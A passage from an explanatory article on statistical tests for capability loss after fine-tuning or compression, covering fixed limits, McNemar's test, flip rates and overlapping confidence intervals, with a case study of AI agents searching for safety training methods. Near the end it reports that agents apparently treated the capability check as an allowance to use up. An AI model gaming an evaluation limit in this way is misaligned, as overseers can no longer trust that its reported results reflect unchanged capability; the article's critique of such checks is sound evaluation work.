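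Passing that model is an error if the developer wants to claim that capability has not fallen. If the developer considers any loss up to 2 points acceptable, passing it is correct, but the developer should then report "no loss above 2 points" rather than "no regression". The rule is also unreliable for that claim. A model whose true loss is exactly 2 points passes half the time, however many questions there are, and with 200 questions a model that has lost 3 points still passes about a third of the time. To use 2 points as a margin, the developer would need to require an observed drop well below 2 points, as a non-inferiority test does.

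*Fool's Gold* (2026) is unusually careful to distinguish an estimate below the limit from an interval entirely below it. It reports a rise of 0.085 in refusals of harmless requests, with an interval of 0.059 to 0.111, and calls this only a "point-estimate pass" because the interval extends above its limit of 0.10.

With few questions, the false alarm rate also depends on whether the rule flags a drop of exactly 2 points. The 21% figure comes from treating the observed drop as continuous, but on 200 questions the drop moves in steps of half a point. The rate is about 18% if the rule flags only drops of *more than* 2 points, and about 24% if it flags drops of *2 points or more*.

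The discordance rate matters more. The false alarm rate of the 2-point rule on 200 questions rises from about 10% to 29% as the discordance rate increases from 0.05 to 0.25, the range suggested earlier for fine-tuned models.

### A significance test at a level nobody chose

A one-sided significance test at the 5% level flags a model if its observed drop is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, because a normal variable exceeds that value 5% of the time. It too compares the observed drop with a limit:

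t = 1.645 × √(d/N)

The 5% test's limit shrinks as the number of questions grows. With a fixed limit, the significance level changes instead. For t = 0.02 and d = 0.12, the 2-point rule and the 5% test are the same when N = 0.12 × (1.645/0.02)², or about 810 questions.

| Questions | False alarm rate of the 2-point rule | Limit that a 5% test would use |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 10% | 2.5 points |
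| 810 | 5% | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3% | 1.8 points |
| 12,000 | Less than one in a billion | 0.5 points |

A developer who applies a 2-point limit to several benchmarks applies a different standard to each. At the median discordance rates Singh found, the false alarm rate is about 10% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. On MMLU, the limit would almost never produce a false alarm, but it would miss most true losses of 1.5 points.

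Changing which questions are in a benchmark can also change whether a model passes a fixed threshold, even when the evidence of lost capability stays the same. Suppose the developer deletes 100 of the 176 questions on which the two models in the worked example got the same result. There are still 14 lost questions and 10 gained, but the observed drop is now 4 points, so the model fails. The standard error has also doubled, from 2.45 to 4.9 points, so the drop is still 0.82 standard errors and a significance test gives the same result. Kübler and colleagues conclude from this that no fixed accuracy threshold can be robust across models and datasets. A 2024 paper on compressed models by Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues treated differences of up to 2% as negligible. Kübler and colleagues criticise that limit as arbitrary and say it ignores estimation error. When they applied it to compressed models,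 it missed several losses that their per-question test detected.

On a small benchmark of 200 questions, the 2-point limit catches a true loss of 3 points about 66% of the time, compared with about 34% for the 5% test. But its false alarm rate is 21% instead of 5%. The 2-point limit is probably better for checking a helpful-only model, where a missed regression is the worse error. A developer screening dozens of safety methods might prefer the 5% test, since the 2-point limit would discard about a fifth of the methods that cause no loss.

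The 2-point limit has higher power only because it has a higher false alarm rate. A significance test at the 21% level would flag the same models, and the developer could report and defend that level. With a fixed limit, the false alarm rate depends on how many questions the benchmark happens to have and how often the models disagree.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026), an unlearning paper, comes close to using a threshold of zero. It treats any fall in MMLU as a sign of damage, and any other score as a sign that this aspect of the model's usefulness survived. The paper uses MMLU as one of several signals and doesn't reject models for a fall in MMLU alone. A rule that did would reject about half of all models that had lost no capability, whatever the size of the benchmark. With 200 questions, it would catch a true loss of 3 points about 89% of the time.

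### Relative limits

Some limits are a percentage of the starting value. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses one on "retain loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts text it is supposed to keep handling well. The paper treats unlearning as disruptive once retain loss rises more than 0.1% above its initial value. It contrasts this with a 2024 paper by Deeb and Roger that allowed a 5% rise.

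The 0.1% figure is based on an experiment in which the researchers continued unlearning past that point and then fine-tuned the model to bring the forgotten knowledge back. Whatever the model had forgotten before crossing the limit stayed forgotten, while the later unlearning could be reversed. A round number like 2 points usually lacks this kind of justification, but the experiment tested how durable the unlearning is, so it is little help in judging how much lost ability users would notice.

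Relative limits on accuracy can be far too strict at low scores, though they have some appeal because a 2-point loss matters more for a model that started at 20% than for one that started at 90%. Under a relative limit of 2%, a model that starts at 20% can lose 0.4 points. That is less than one question on a 200-question test, so a net loss of one question is enough to fail. If the discordance rate follows Wang's rule of thumb, p(1 − p), a harmless fine-tune would fail about 46% of the time. For a model starting at 90%, the limit is 1.8 points and the false alarm rate is about 20%.

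On multiple-choice tests, it makes more sense to measure the loss relative to accuracy above chance. A model that guesses every answer on MMLU scores about 25%. The smallest original model in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* scored 48%, or 23 points above chance, and the largest scored 67%, or 42 points above. The paper's limit of 0.02 (2 points) therefore allows the smallest model to lose about 9% of its advantage over guessing, but the largest only about 5%.

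### Limits scaled to each benchmark's noise

Another option is to set the limit at a fixed number of standard errors for each benchmark. This keeps the false alarm rate the same across benchmarks, but it allows larger drops on benchmarks with fewer questions, regardless of how important the ability being measured is. At a discordance rate of 0.12, a limit with a 5% false alarm rate allows an observed drop of about 4 points on GPQA Diamond, 2.5 points on the 500 problems of MATH500 and 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions.

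*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compares its safety training method with two others on GPQA Diamond, MATH500 and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Wherever another method scored higher, the difference was within a 95% bootstrap interval, which is computed by repeatedly resampling the results. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 95% interval for a single score near 50% extends about 7 points in each direction, and a difference of several points can fall inside it. The choice of comparison also makes the test easier to pass. In one case, a competing method had reduced the model to single-digit accuracy on all three benchmarks, so scoring higher than that method is little evidence that a model has kept its capability.

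A developer could also flag a model only if its drop exceeds both 2 points and 1.645 standard errors. This keeps false alarms at or below about 5% on small benchmarks and avoids flagging trivial losses on large ones. However, with 200 questions the combined rule is the same as the 5% test, which misses a true loss of 3 points about two-thirds of the time.

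## Per-question outcome tests: McNemar's test and what it detects

A fixed threshold uses only the size of the drop, while McNemar's test also uses the number of results that changed. It compares the number of questions lost with the number gained, as in the coin-toss calculation for 14 losses and 10 gains, which gave a p-value of 0.27.

### Why disagreements behave like coin tosses

On a question drawn at random, let P(lost) be the probability that only the baseline model is right, and P(gained) the probability that only the fine-tuned model is. Questions that both models get right cancel out, so the true loss is

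δ = P(lost) − P(gained)

Now take only the questions on which exactly one model is right. The probability that such a question is a lost one is

q = P(lost) / (P(lost) + P(gained))

Kübler and colleagues call this the degradation probability. It is 1/2 if the models are equally accurate and more than 1/2 if the fine-tuned model is worse. The true loss, δ = d(2q − 1), depends on both q and the discordance rate d.

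Suppose the models disagree on n = b + c questions. If the questions are independent, b follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability q. Under the null hypothesis q is 1/2, so the chance of b or more losses is

p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. With 25 losses and 5 gains, for example, there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) equally likely sequences of losses and gains. Of these, 174,437 contain at least 25 losses, which gives a p-value of 0.00016.

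This is the exact one-sided test. If the fine-tuned model has improved, q is below 1/2 and a large number of losses is even less likely, so a 5% test still raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

The formula leaves out questions on which the models agree, because they contain no information about which model is better. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing questions whose result is unlikely to change. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions that it either always or never solved. Dropping those questions nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the disagreements between the original model and a version with 4-bit weights, and 89% of those between the original and a more mildly compressed version.

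The shortcut is riskier for fine-tuning than for compression. Compression mostly disturbs answers the model was already unsure about, whereas narrow training might destroy a skill the baseline model had mastered. Trimming removes the questions the baseline model always gets right, which are the ones that would reveal such a loss.

### McNemar's statistic and the choice of one or two sides

The test is much older than language models. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, presented two formulas for judging such a difference and pointed out that one of them has a chi-square equivalent. Under the null hypothesis, b has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The distance of b from its mean, in standard deviations, is

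z = (b − n/2)/(√n/2) = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Squaring z gives McNemar's statistic:

(b − c)²/(b + c)

If there is no true loss and n is reasonably large, this approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Dividing the numerator and denominator of z by N shows that z is the observed drop divided by its paired standard error, √(d/N).

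Squaring removes the sign, so the statistic is the same for 25 losses and 5 gains as for 5 losses and 25 gains. The test is therefore two-sided, meaning it can detect a difference in either direction. Its exact version doubles the one-sided p-value. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they are looking only for degradation, and halving the p-value makes the test more sensitive to it.

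A one-sided test suits a capability check for the same reason, provided the developer chooses it before seeing the results. Someone who looks at which model scored lower and then tests in that direction doubles the false alarm rate. Many software packages report the two-sided p-value by default, and a two-sided 5% test flags a loss only if the one-sided p-value is below 2.5%.

### One drop at four discordance rates

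In each row of this table, the fine-tuned model answers 20 fewer of the 200 questions correctly, a drop of 10 percentage points. The p-values are exact.

| Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Discordance rate | McNemar's statistic | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 15% | 13.3 | 0.00016 | 0.0003 |
| 40 | 20 | 30% | 6.7 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 40 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| 80 | 60 | 70% | 2.9 | 0.054 | 0.11 |

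Any fixed threshold gives all four models the same result. Under McNemar's test, the evidence of a loss weakens down the table, because losses make up 83% of the disagreements in the top row but only 57% in the bottom row. A one-sided 5% test flags the model in the third row, but an exact two-sided test doesn't, even though McNemar's approximate statistic is above the two-sided cutoff of 3.84. Computers can calculate the exact p-value instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation. With very few disagreements, though, the exact test is conservative, and some statisticians prefer a variant called mid-p.

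The discordance rates in the bottom two rows are extreme, since a fine-tuned model normally agrees with its baseline much more often. At a rate of 25%, the top of the range suggested earlier, a 10-point drop on 200 questions means 35 losses and 15 gains, with a p-value of 0.003. Drops that large are significant at any plausible discordance rate.

For smaller drops, the discordance rate can determine whether the result is statistically significant. A 4-point drop on 200 questions could come from nine losses and one gain, which gives a discordance rate of 5% and a p-value of 0.011. It could also come from 29 losses and 21 gains, which gives a rate of 25% and a p-value of 0.16.

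### The test on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues ran the most thorough trial of the test on language models. They used Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, Mistral Small 3.1 and a pruned version of the plain Llama-3.1 8B model. The models answered 25,282 questions from six benchmarks covering reasoning, science, maths, general knowledge and instruction following. The 70B model's total was 20,282 because the researchers left out the maths benchmark, where a parsing mismatch had reduced even the original model's score to near zero.

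They first tested four changes to the 8B model's setup that should do no harm: repeating the same command, switching to different serving software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and moving to an older type of processor. These runs changed the results on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, but gains and losses nearly balanced, and the test flagged none of the runs. In the plain repeat, 328 of the 331 changed results were on the maths benchmark, probably because its long written solutions are more exposed to rounding differences.

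The table shows these reruns and the most informative of the compressed models. A negative drop means the altered model scored higher. The "cache" stores a model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed.

| Model and change | Drop (points) | Lost | Gained | Discordance rate | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command repeated | −0.02 | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
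| 8B, older processors | −0.14 | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating-point version | −0.04 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.79 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.000017 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 70B, 8-bit cache and attention | 0.29 | 453 | 395 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit integer version | 0.61 | 485 | 362 | 4.2% | 0.000013 |
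| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 1,454 | 1,235 | 10.6% | 0.000013 |
| 8B base, pruned | 2.59 | 2,981 | 2,325 | 21.0% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A 2-point limit would flag only the last of these models. It would pass the 8B model with 4-bit weights, even though 438 more of that model's answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce an imbalance that large only a few times in 10^15 trials.

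Pairing makes the evidence for the 0.79-point drop much stronger. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points and a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence from 25,000 questions. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors. Correlation between questions on the same subject could make the true standard error larger, but it would have to increase the variance more than sixfold to make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

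The reruns help check the whole evaluation setup, but four of them provide little evidence of how often the test raises false alarms. A test with a 20% false alarm rate would pass all four harmless reruns 41% of the time. Better evidence comes from the binomial calculation and from the researchers' simulations, in which rejection rates stayed at or below about 5% when the models were equally good.

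A flagged model has not necessarily lost any ability. The 70B model with 4-bit weights dropped 39 points, which Kübler and colleagues attributed to a bug in the serving software because the drop was much less severe when they spot-checked the model in a different program. McNemar's test can rule out chance as an explanation, but not a software fault or a broken answer format.

### Can the test detect a loss of 0.3 points?

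Kübler and colleagues say that their tests can "confidently" attribute drops of 0.3% to real degradation, but the evidence is weaker than that word suggests. The claim is based on the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, which lost 453 questions and gained 395.

The one-sided p-value for all questions together is 0.025, so a one-sided test at the 5% level flags the model. The two-sided p-value is 0.0502, just above the 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the true loss runs from almost zero to 0.57 percentage points. If correlation between questions increased the variance by half, the one-sided result would not be significant either.

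The paper also counts a model as significantly worse if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%. The other two tests combine results across benchmarks in different ways. This rule can raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the simulated rate was usually lower. The simplest correction that guarantees an overall false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least one p-value below 1.7%, but the three here were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. The researchers also compared 17 altered models with their originals, which gave them many chances to find a p-value around 2.5%.

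The any-of-three rule would flag an even smaller drop. The 8B model with 8-bit weights scored 0.11 points lower, with 577 losses and 549 gains. The test on all questions together gave a p-value of 0.21, but the other two gave values of about 0.013, mainly because the model lost 17 questions on GPQA and gained only 4. That might be a real loss confined to difficult science questions, or chance. The paper does not list this model among those its tests clearly flagged.

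The test's power, meaning how often it would detect a true loss of a given size, is a fairer measure than any single case. For a true loss of 0.3 points, the power is about 67% at the 70B model's discordance rate of 4.2% with 20,282 questions. It is about 48% at the 9% rate of the 8B model with the compressed cache, even with 25,282 questions. To reach 80% power, the true loss would have to be about 0.36 points in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The test can therefore realistically detect losses of half a point on this suite, but for some models it would detect a loss of 0.3 points only about half the time. The evidence for the larger drops in the table does not depend on any of these choices.

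### Several answers per question, and partial credit

McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per question from each model. A developer who asks every question several times to reduce noise can't enter each attempt as a separate question. In an extreme example from Kübler and colleagues, a model gives identical answers every time, so asking each question ten times multiplies b and c by ten and makes the p-value far smaller without adding any information.

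The remedy is to average each model's results on each question and then apply a permutation test to the differences between the models. If the models are equally good, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. A program flips the signs at random many thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. For right-or-wrong scores, this gives almost exactly the same p-value as McNemar's test.

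The researchers applied this test to the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, which answered each question 24 times across three levels of reasoning effort. The test did not flag a rerun of the unchanged model, which scored 0.47 points higher, or a version with a compressed cache, which scored 0.16 points lower. It flagged a version with its context cut from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, which scored 7 points lower.

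The same method works for partial credit. On TruthfulQA, scored by how much each written answer overlaps with reference answers, the score of an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B fell from 59.2% to 58.2%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014. When each answer's score was first converted to a pass or a fail, the p-value rose to 0.047, because small drops that didn't cross the pass mark no longer counted.

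### Losses hidden by gains

McNemar's test detects a net loss of accuracy on a set of questions. If fine-tuning removes some abilities and adds others, and the gains and losses on those questions balance, accuracy does not fall and the test does not detect the lost abilities.

Singh gives an example from the collection of compressed models. On one MMLU subject with 198 questions, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model got 34 questions (17.17%) wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. The two models had identical accuracy and the two-sided p-value was 1, although a third of the results had changed. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a set this small, and that the case comes from the noisier part of the collection. Among all 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the median discordance rate was 7.2%.

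Cancellation occurs in safety measurements too. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, gave a safety-trained Brazilian Portuguese model and an independently developed one the same 184 requests that a model should not refuse. Each model refused 17, with no overlap, so McNemar's test again gave a p-value of 1. The refusal rates were equal, but a user who switched models would have a different set of harmless requests refused.

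In a study of fine-tuning, gains in one language partly offset losses in another. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on questions about Bangladeshi law. Before and after training, they tested each model on two years of the national bar exam, in Bangla and in English translation, with and without extracts from the law. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all three runs. The two smaller models improved significantly. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, got 25 fewer correct results out of 1,200 after training, with an adjusted p-value of 0.27 from a test that kept all versions of a question together. Its correct results fell by 35 out of 600 in English and rose by 10 in Bangla.

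Fine-tuning may have made the model's English answers less consistent without reducing its legal knowledge. If a question counts as correct when the model answers it correctly in at least two of the three runs, the net change in English is zero, and the gain in Bangla grows to 21. The result of a per-question test therefore depends on how a correct answer is defined.

Equal numbers of losses and gains can come from harmless causes, such as randomness in the answers or reshuffled guesses, or from two real changes in opposite directions. The total counts look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer can choose the skills or languages that matter beforehand and count losses and gains separately for each. Real damage tends to concentrate in a category, whereas reshuffled guesses should leave losses and gains roughly balanced in every category.

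### Flip rates as a measure of changed behaviour

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) count how often answers change between right and wrong in either direction. They call each change a *flip*, so their flip rate is the same as the discordance rate. They compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with six methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of results flipped, and only one method had a negligible flip rate.

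They were puzzled that gains nearly matched losses, because they expected random disturbance to do more harm than good. A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and when it gets a four-option question wrong, only one of the three other options is right. Their explanation was that models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's chosen option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to overturn a narrow lead, so one 4-bit method changed 13.2% of this model's wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

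Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, which makes distance from the original a better criterion than accuracy. They also report that models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a free-form conversation test judged by GPT-4. If so, flips may indicate damage that multiple-choice accuracy misses. But the drop-in replacement argument applies less well to fine-tuning, since developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour.

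A more basic problem with using the flip rate to test for lost capability is that harmless reruns also flip answers, as Kübler and colleagues found, and sampling can flip far more of them. In the repeated MMLU-Pro runs described above, sampling alone flipped about 20% of results each time. The compressed cache, which did reduce accuracy, flipped 15% on the same benchmark.

Kübler and colleagues also tried flagging any model with a flip rate of at least 5%, a threshold they took from Dutta and colleagues. This flags the 8-bit floating-point version of the 8B model, which lost 1,095 questions and gained 1,106. It doesn't flag the 8-bit integer version of the 70B model, for which there is strong evidence of a loss. They conclude that there is no principled null hypothesis for flips, because no flip rate corresponds to "no degradation". Rerunning the baseline model under the same settings does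 provide a reference point. If reruns flip 2% of results and the fine-tuned model flips 9%, the fine-tuned model's behaviour has changed, but the flip rate doesn't show whether it got better or worse.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, use a formula equivalent to the one for δ above, in which the change in score depends on the volume of disagreement and the share of it that consists of gains. They studied 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another, using a standard measure of the distance between a compressed model's word-by-word predictions and the original's. Across all versions, scores tended to be lower at larger distances, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among versions close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was significant, although distance still tracked the volume of disagreement.

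The researchers defined "close to the original" as the range where the correlation was no longer significant, so the definition itself produces part of this contrast. Still, the result fits the table of compressed models above, where two versions of the 8B model had almost the same flip rate but only one had got worse. Distance measures can reveal heavy damage with little effort, but to detect a loss of a point or two, the developer needs to know the direction of the changes.

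### Does every trivial loss become significant?

Two different models almost never have exactly equal accuracy, so with enough questions a significance test will flag any loss, however trivial. This is a common objection to significance tests, but at a discordance rate of 12%, an 80% chance of flagging a true loss of 0.1 points requires about 740,000 questions. If developers have only a few hundred questions, the test will miss losses they would care about.

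The objection matters for suites with tens of thousands of questions, where a drop of a third of a point can be statistically significant. A p-value alone is then a poor basis for rejecting a model, so the developer should also look at the confidence interval. For the 8B model with the compressed cache, the 95% interval for the loss is 0.4 to 1.2 points. A developer who had set a 2-point margin in advance, as Singh recommends, could report both that the model had got worse and that the loss was within the margin.

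A small average loss can also include a substantial loss on one kind of task. The 8B model with 4-bit weights fell by 1.73 points overall. It fell by 0.4 points on a set of reasoning tasks but by 4 points on the maths benchmark, where it lost 573 questions and gained 371. A 2-point limit on the average would pass this model, though someone who uses it mainly for maths would have good reason to care about the 4-point drop.

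## Non-overlapping confidence intervals: a case from 2026 alignment research

Many evaluations report each model's score with its own 95% confidence interval, and readers often compare two models by checking whether the intervals overlap. Used as a test for capability regression, this rule fails a fine-tuned model only if its whole interval lies below the baseline model's. The rule doesn't require per-question results and adjusts to the number of questions, but it is much more lenient than it looks.

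Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), used this rule to screen safety training methods. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a safety score and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total. A capability check could disqualify a method regardless of its safety score.

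### The check and what it passed

The check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. Chen and colleagues drew these at random once and used the same questions for every model and method. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks fell entirely below the untrained model's.

The table shows how the ten reported methods, one for each kind of misbehaviour, did on the check. All ten passed.

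| Benchmark | Questions | Change in accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 300 | Level or higher in eight runs |
| GSM8K | 200 | Level or higher in seven runs, but down 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias |
| IFEval | 200 | Down in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them |

The five large IFEval drops came from the runs on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The 10-point GSM8K drop came from a sixth run, on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Six of the ten reported methods therefore lost at least 9.5 points on some benchmark.

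Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, at these sample sizes, a method passes unless the drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points, so the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. They also identify instruction following as the ability that declined in exchange for the safety gains.

The headline claims are stronger. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues describe their methods as preserving general capability, though in the web version's summary they write "largely preserving". In its announcement, Anthropic claims fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". It does warn that accepted methods may have harmed abilities the team didn't measure, but instruction following, which the team measured, fell in every run.

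### Two errors added together

The leniency comes from how the rule combines the uncertainty in the two scores. A 95% interval for one model's accuracy extends in each direction by

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For an accuracy of 70% on 200 questions, the half-width is 6.35 points. If both models score around 70%, their intervals separate only when the drop exceeds the sum of the two half-widths, 12.7 points. That sum is 11.1 points at 80% accuracy and 13.9 at 50%, roughly the range given in the appendix.

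Adding the half-widths allows for a baseline score that is too high by 6.35 points and a fine-tuned score that is too low by 6.35 points in the same evaluation. If the two errors are independent, they rarely line up like that. The variances add instead, so the half-width for the difference is

√(6.35² + 6.35²) = 9.0 points

A drop of 12.7 points is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good models tested on separate samples would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time. The overlap rule is therefore a two-sided test at a level of about 0.6%, even though it uses 95% intervals. The capability check fails a model only for scoring lower, so its false alarm rate for independent samples would be half that, or about one in 360.

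Statisticians have long known that this rule is stricter than a 5% test. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared it with the standard test, and Giles (2017) puts its true significance level at about 0.5%. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, confirmed this by simulation. In a typical case, they drew two samples from one population 10,000 times, and the 95% intervals failed to overlap in 0.54% of the draws. They found that intervals of about 84% mimic a two-sided 5% test, and intervals of about 76% mimic a two-sided 10% test. A one-sided 5% capability check should use the 76% intervals, because it has the same cutoff as a two-sided 10% test.

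Overlapping intervals are therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists "overlap means no significant difference" among the common misreadings of confidence intervals. In *Inference by eye*, Cumming (2008) gives a rule of thumb for independent samples. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and it reaches 0.05 when they overlap by about a quarter of one interval's full width. Chen and colleagues explain that their large drops passed because each one "sits inside its confidence interval", which a reader could easily take to mean that chance explains the drops.

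In a run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the team also used this rule to reject methods that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Refusals were scored from 1 (no unjustified refusal) to 10 (the worst). The untrained model averaged 1.011, with an interval reaching 1.024. The winning method averaged 1.047, with an interval starting at 1.024, so the intervals just touched and the method passed. If the intervals are roughly symmetric, an ordinary two-sided test for independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.008. The winning model very probably refuses harmless requests more often than the original, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say the check guarantees, but an increase of 0.04 on a ten-point scale is too small for most users to notice.

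### Ignoring the shared questions

The 9.0-point figure still treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. With pairing, the standard error depends on the discordance rate, and the drop needed to fail a model falls further:

| Rule, for 200 questions and accuracies around 70% | Drop needed to fail |
|---|---|
| Two 95% intervals must not overlap | 12.7 points |
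| Two-sided 5% test for independent samples | 9.0 points |
| One-sided 5% test for independent samples | 7.5 points |
| One-sided 5% paired test, discordance rate 25% | 5.8 points |
| One-sided 5% paired test, discordance rate 12% | 4.0 points |

For paired results, the overlap rule's false alarm rate is roughly one in 6,000 at a discordance rate of 25% and well under one in a million at 12%. Hardly any developer needs that much protection from false alarms, and it causes the rule to miss many regressions. If fine-tuning lowered a model's true accuracy from 70% to 60% with a discordance rate of 25%, the overlap rule would detect the loss about 18% of the time, whereas a one-sided 5% paired test would detect it about 89% of the time. The true loss would have to be about 16 points for the overlap rule to detect it 80% of the time.

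Chen and colleagues say they chose the number of questions to make the intervals tight enough to catch a real regression. They had enough questions to detect losses of 10 points, but the non-overlap rule was the problem. They used better methods elsewhere in the study. For the larger models, they compared safety scores before and after training over the same conversations, and in one figure they combined two intervals by adding their squares.

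### A 10-point drop under three rules

The reward-hacking method's 10-point drop on GSM8K is a net loss of 20 questions out of 200. The three rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point limit | Fail | None |
| Non-overlapping 95% intervals | Pass | Fails if the baseline accuracy is above about 89% or below about 21% |
| McNemar's test, one-sided 5% | Fail | Passes if about two thirds or more of the results changed |

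This comparison is recalculated from the published drop and does not appear in Chen and colleagues' paper. The paper reports overall scores without the counts of lost and gained questions, so the exact p-value for McNemar's test is unknown. The verdict holds anyway, because two models with completely unrelated results would disagree on at most about half the questions, and even then a net loss of 20 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.028. Disagreement on as many as two thirds would require the fine-tuned model to do better on the questions its baseline got wrong than on the ones it got right.

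The large IFEval drops lead to the same conclusion. IFEval counts a prompt as correct only if the reply obeys every instruction in it, so each model has one right-or-wrong result per prompt and McNemar's test applies. The smallest of the five drops, 9.5 points, is significant at any discordance rate up to about 60%. The drops are also significant without pairing, because a one-sided 5% test for independent samples requires a drop of at most 8.2 points on 200 questions, whatever the accuracy. Six of the ten reported methods would fail that test on at least one benchmark. If none of the methods had done harm, testing each on three benchmarks at the 5% level would fail at most 15% of them on average.

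The 5-point GSM8K drop in the social-bias run is a net loss of ten questions. This is significant under McNemar's test only if the two models disagree on at most 15% of the questions. Singh's median disagreement rate for GSM8K is below that limit, but the upper quartile is above it, so we need the per-question results to tell whether the drop is significant.

IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, which is further evidence of a real loss. If the fine-tuned models were as good as their baselines, ten independent comparisons would all show a drop about once in a thousand times. These ten were not independent, because they used the same prompts and only five baseline models. If each baseline model counts as one comparison, the chance is still only 1 in 32.

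The large IFEval drops also have a plausible cause. One agent, working on deception, warned in its proposal that a model trained to ignore pressure added to a question may learn to ignore all added text, including harmless instructions about format. IFEval tests whether models follow such instructions. The agent's method included extra training examples to prevent this, and it became the winning method for deception, but the deception run was still one of the five with a large IFEval drop.

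### The case for a lenient check

Chen and colleagues ran the check on every submitted method, so it had to be quick. All three benchmarks together take minutes on one graphics processor. The need for speed is a good reason to use 700 questions instead of many thousands, but it doesn't justify the overlap rule. The evaluator had already marked both models' answers to every question, and McNemar's test needs only counts of the questions on which the marks differed. Even without those counts, switching from 95% to 76% intervals would have lowered the limit from 12.7 points to about 7.5 with no extra computation.

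A better defence is that the check filtered methods during a search. The agents built on one another's methods, so a false alarm could end a promising line of work, while a later, stricter check could still catch a harmful method that the filter missed. The filter did catch large losses. In a run on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 24 of the 90 rejected submissions failed on GSM8K, including the four with the highest safety scores of any submission. Those four also failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests, so the capability check did not change which method won.

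This defence works only if the later check is done. Chen and colleagues gave their leading methods further safety tests, including simulated conversations and a benchmark the agents had never seen, but the capability results they report for the ten winners come from the original filter. They could have retested just those ten models on more questions with little extra compute. MMLU alone has more than 13,000 test questions that the filter didn't use.

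A lenient limit can also affect which methods a search finds. The agents were trying to maximise a safety score and learned after each attempt whether the method had passed on capability, so any loss below the limit carried no penalty. If the search had used up that allowance, we would expect drops just inside the limit, like the observed 9.5 to 12 points. But this kind of safety training may also cause drops of that size regardless of the limit. The agents did consider capability, since 63% of the proposed methods included a component meant to keep the model close to its original abilities. One agent's note to the others recommended a way to "buy back capability margin", which suggests that the agent treated the limit as something to manage.

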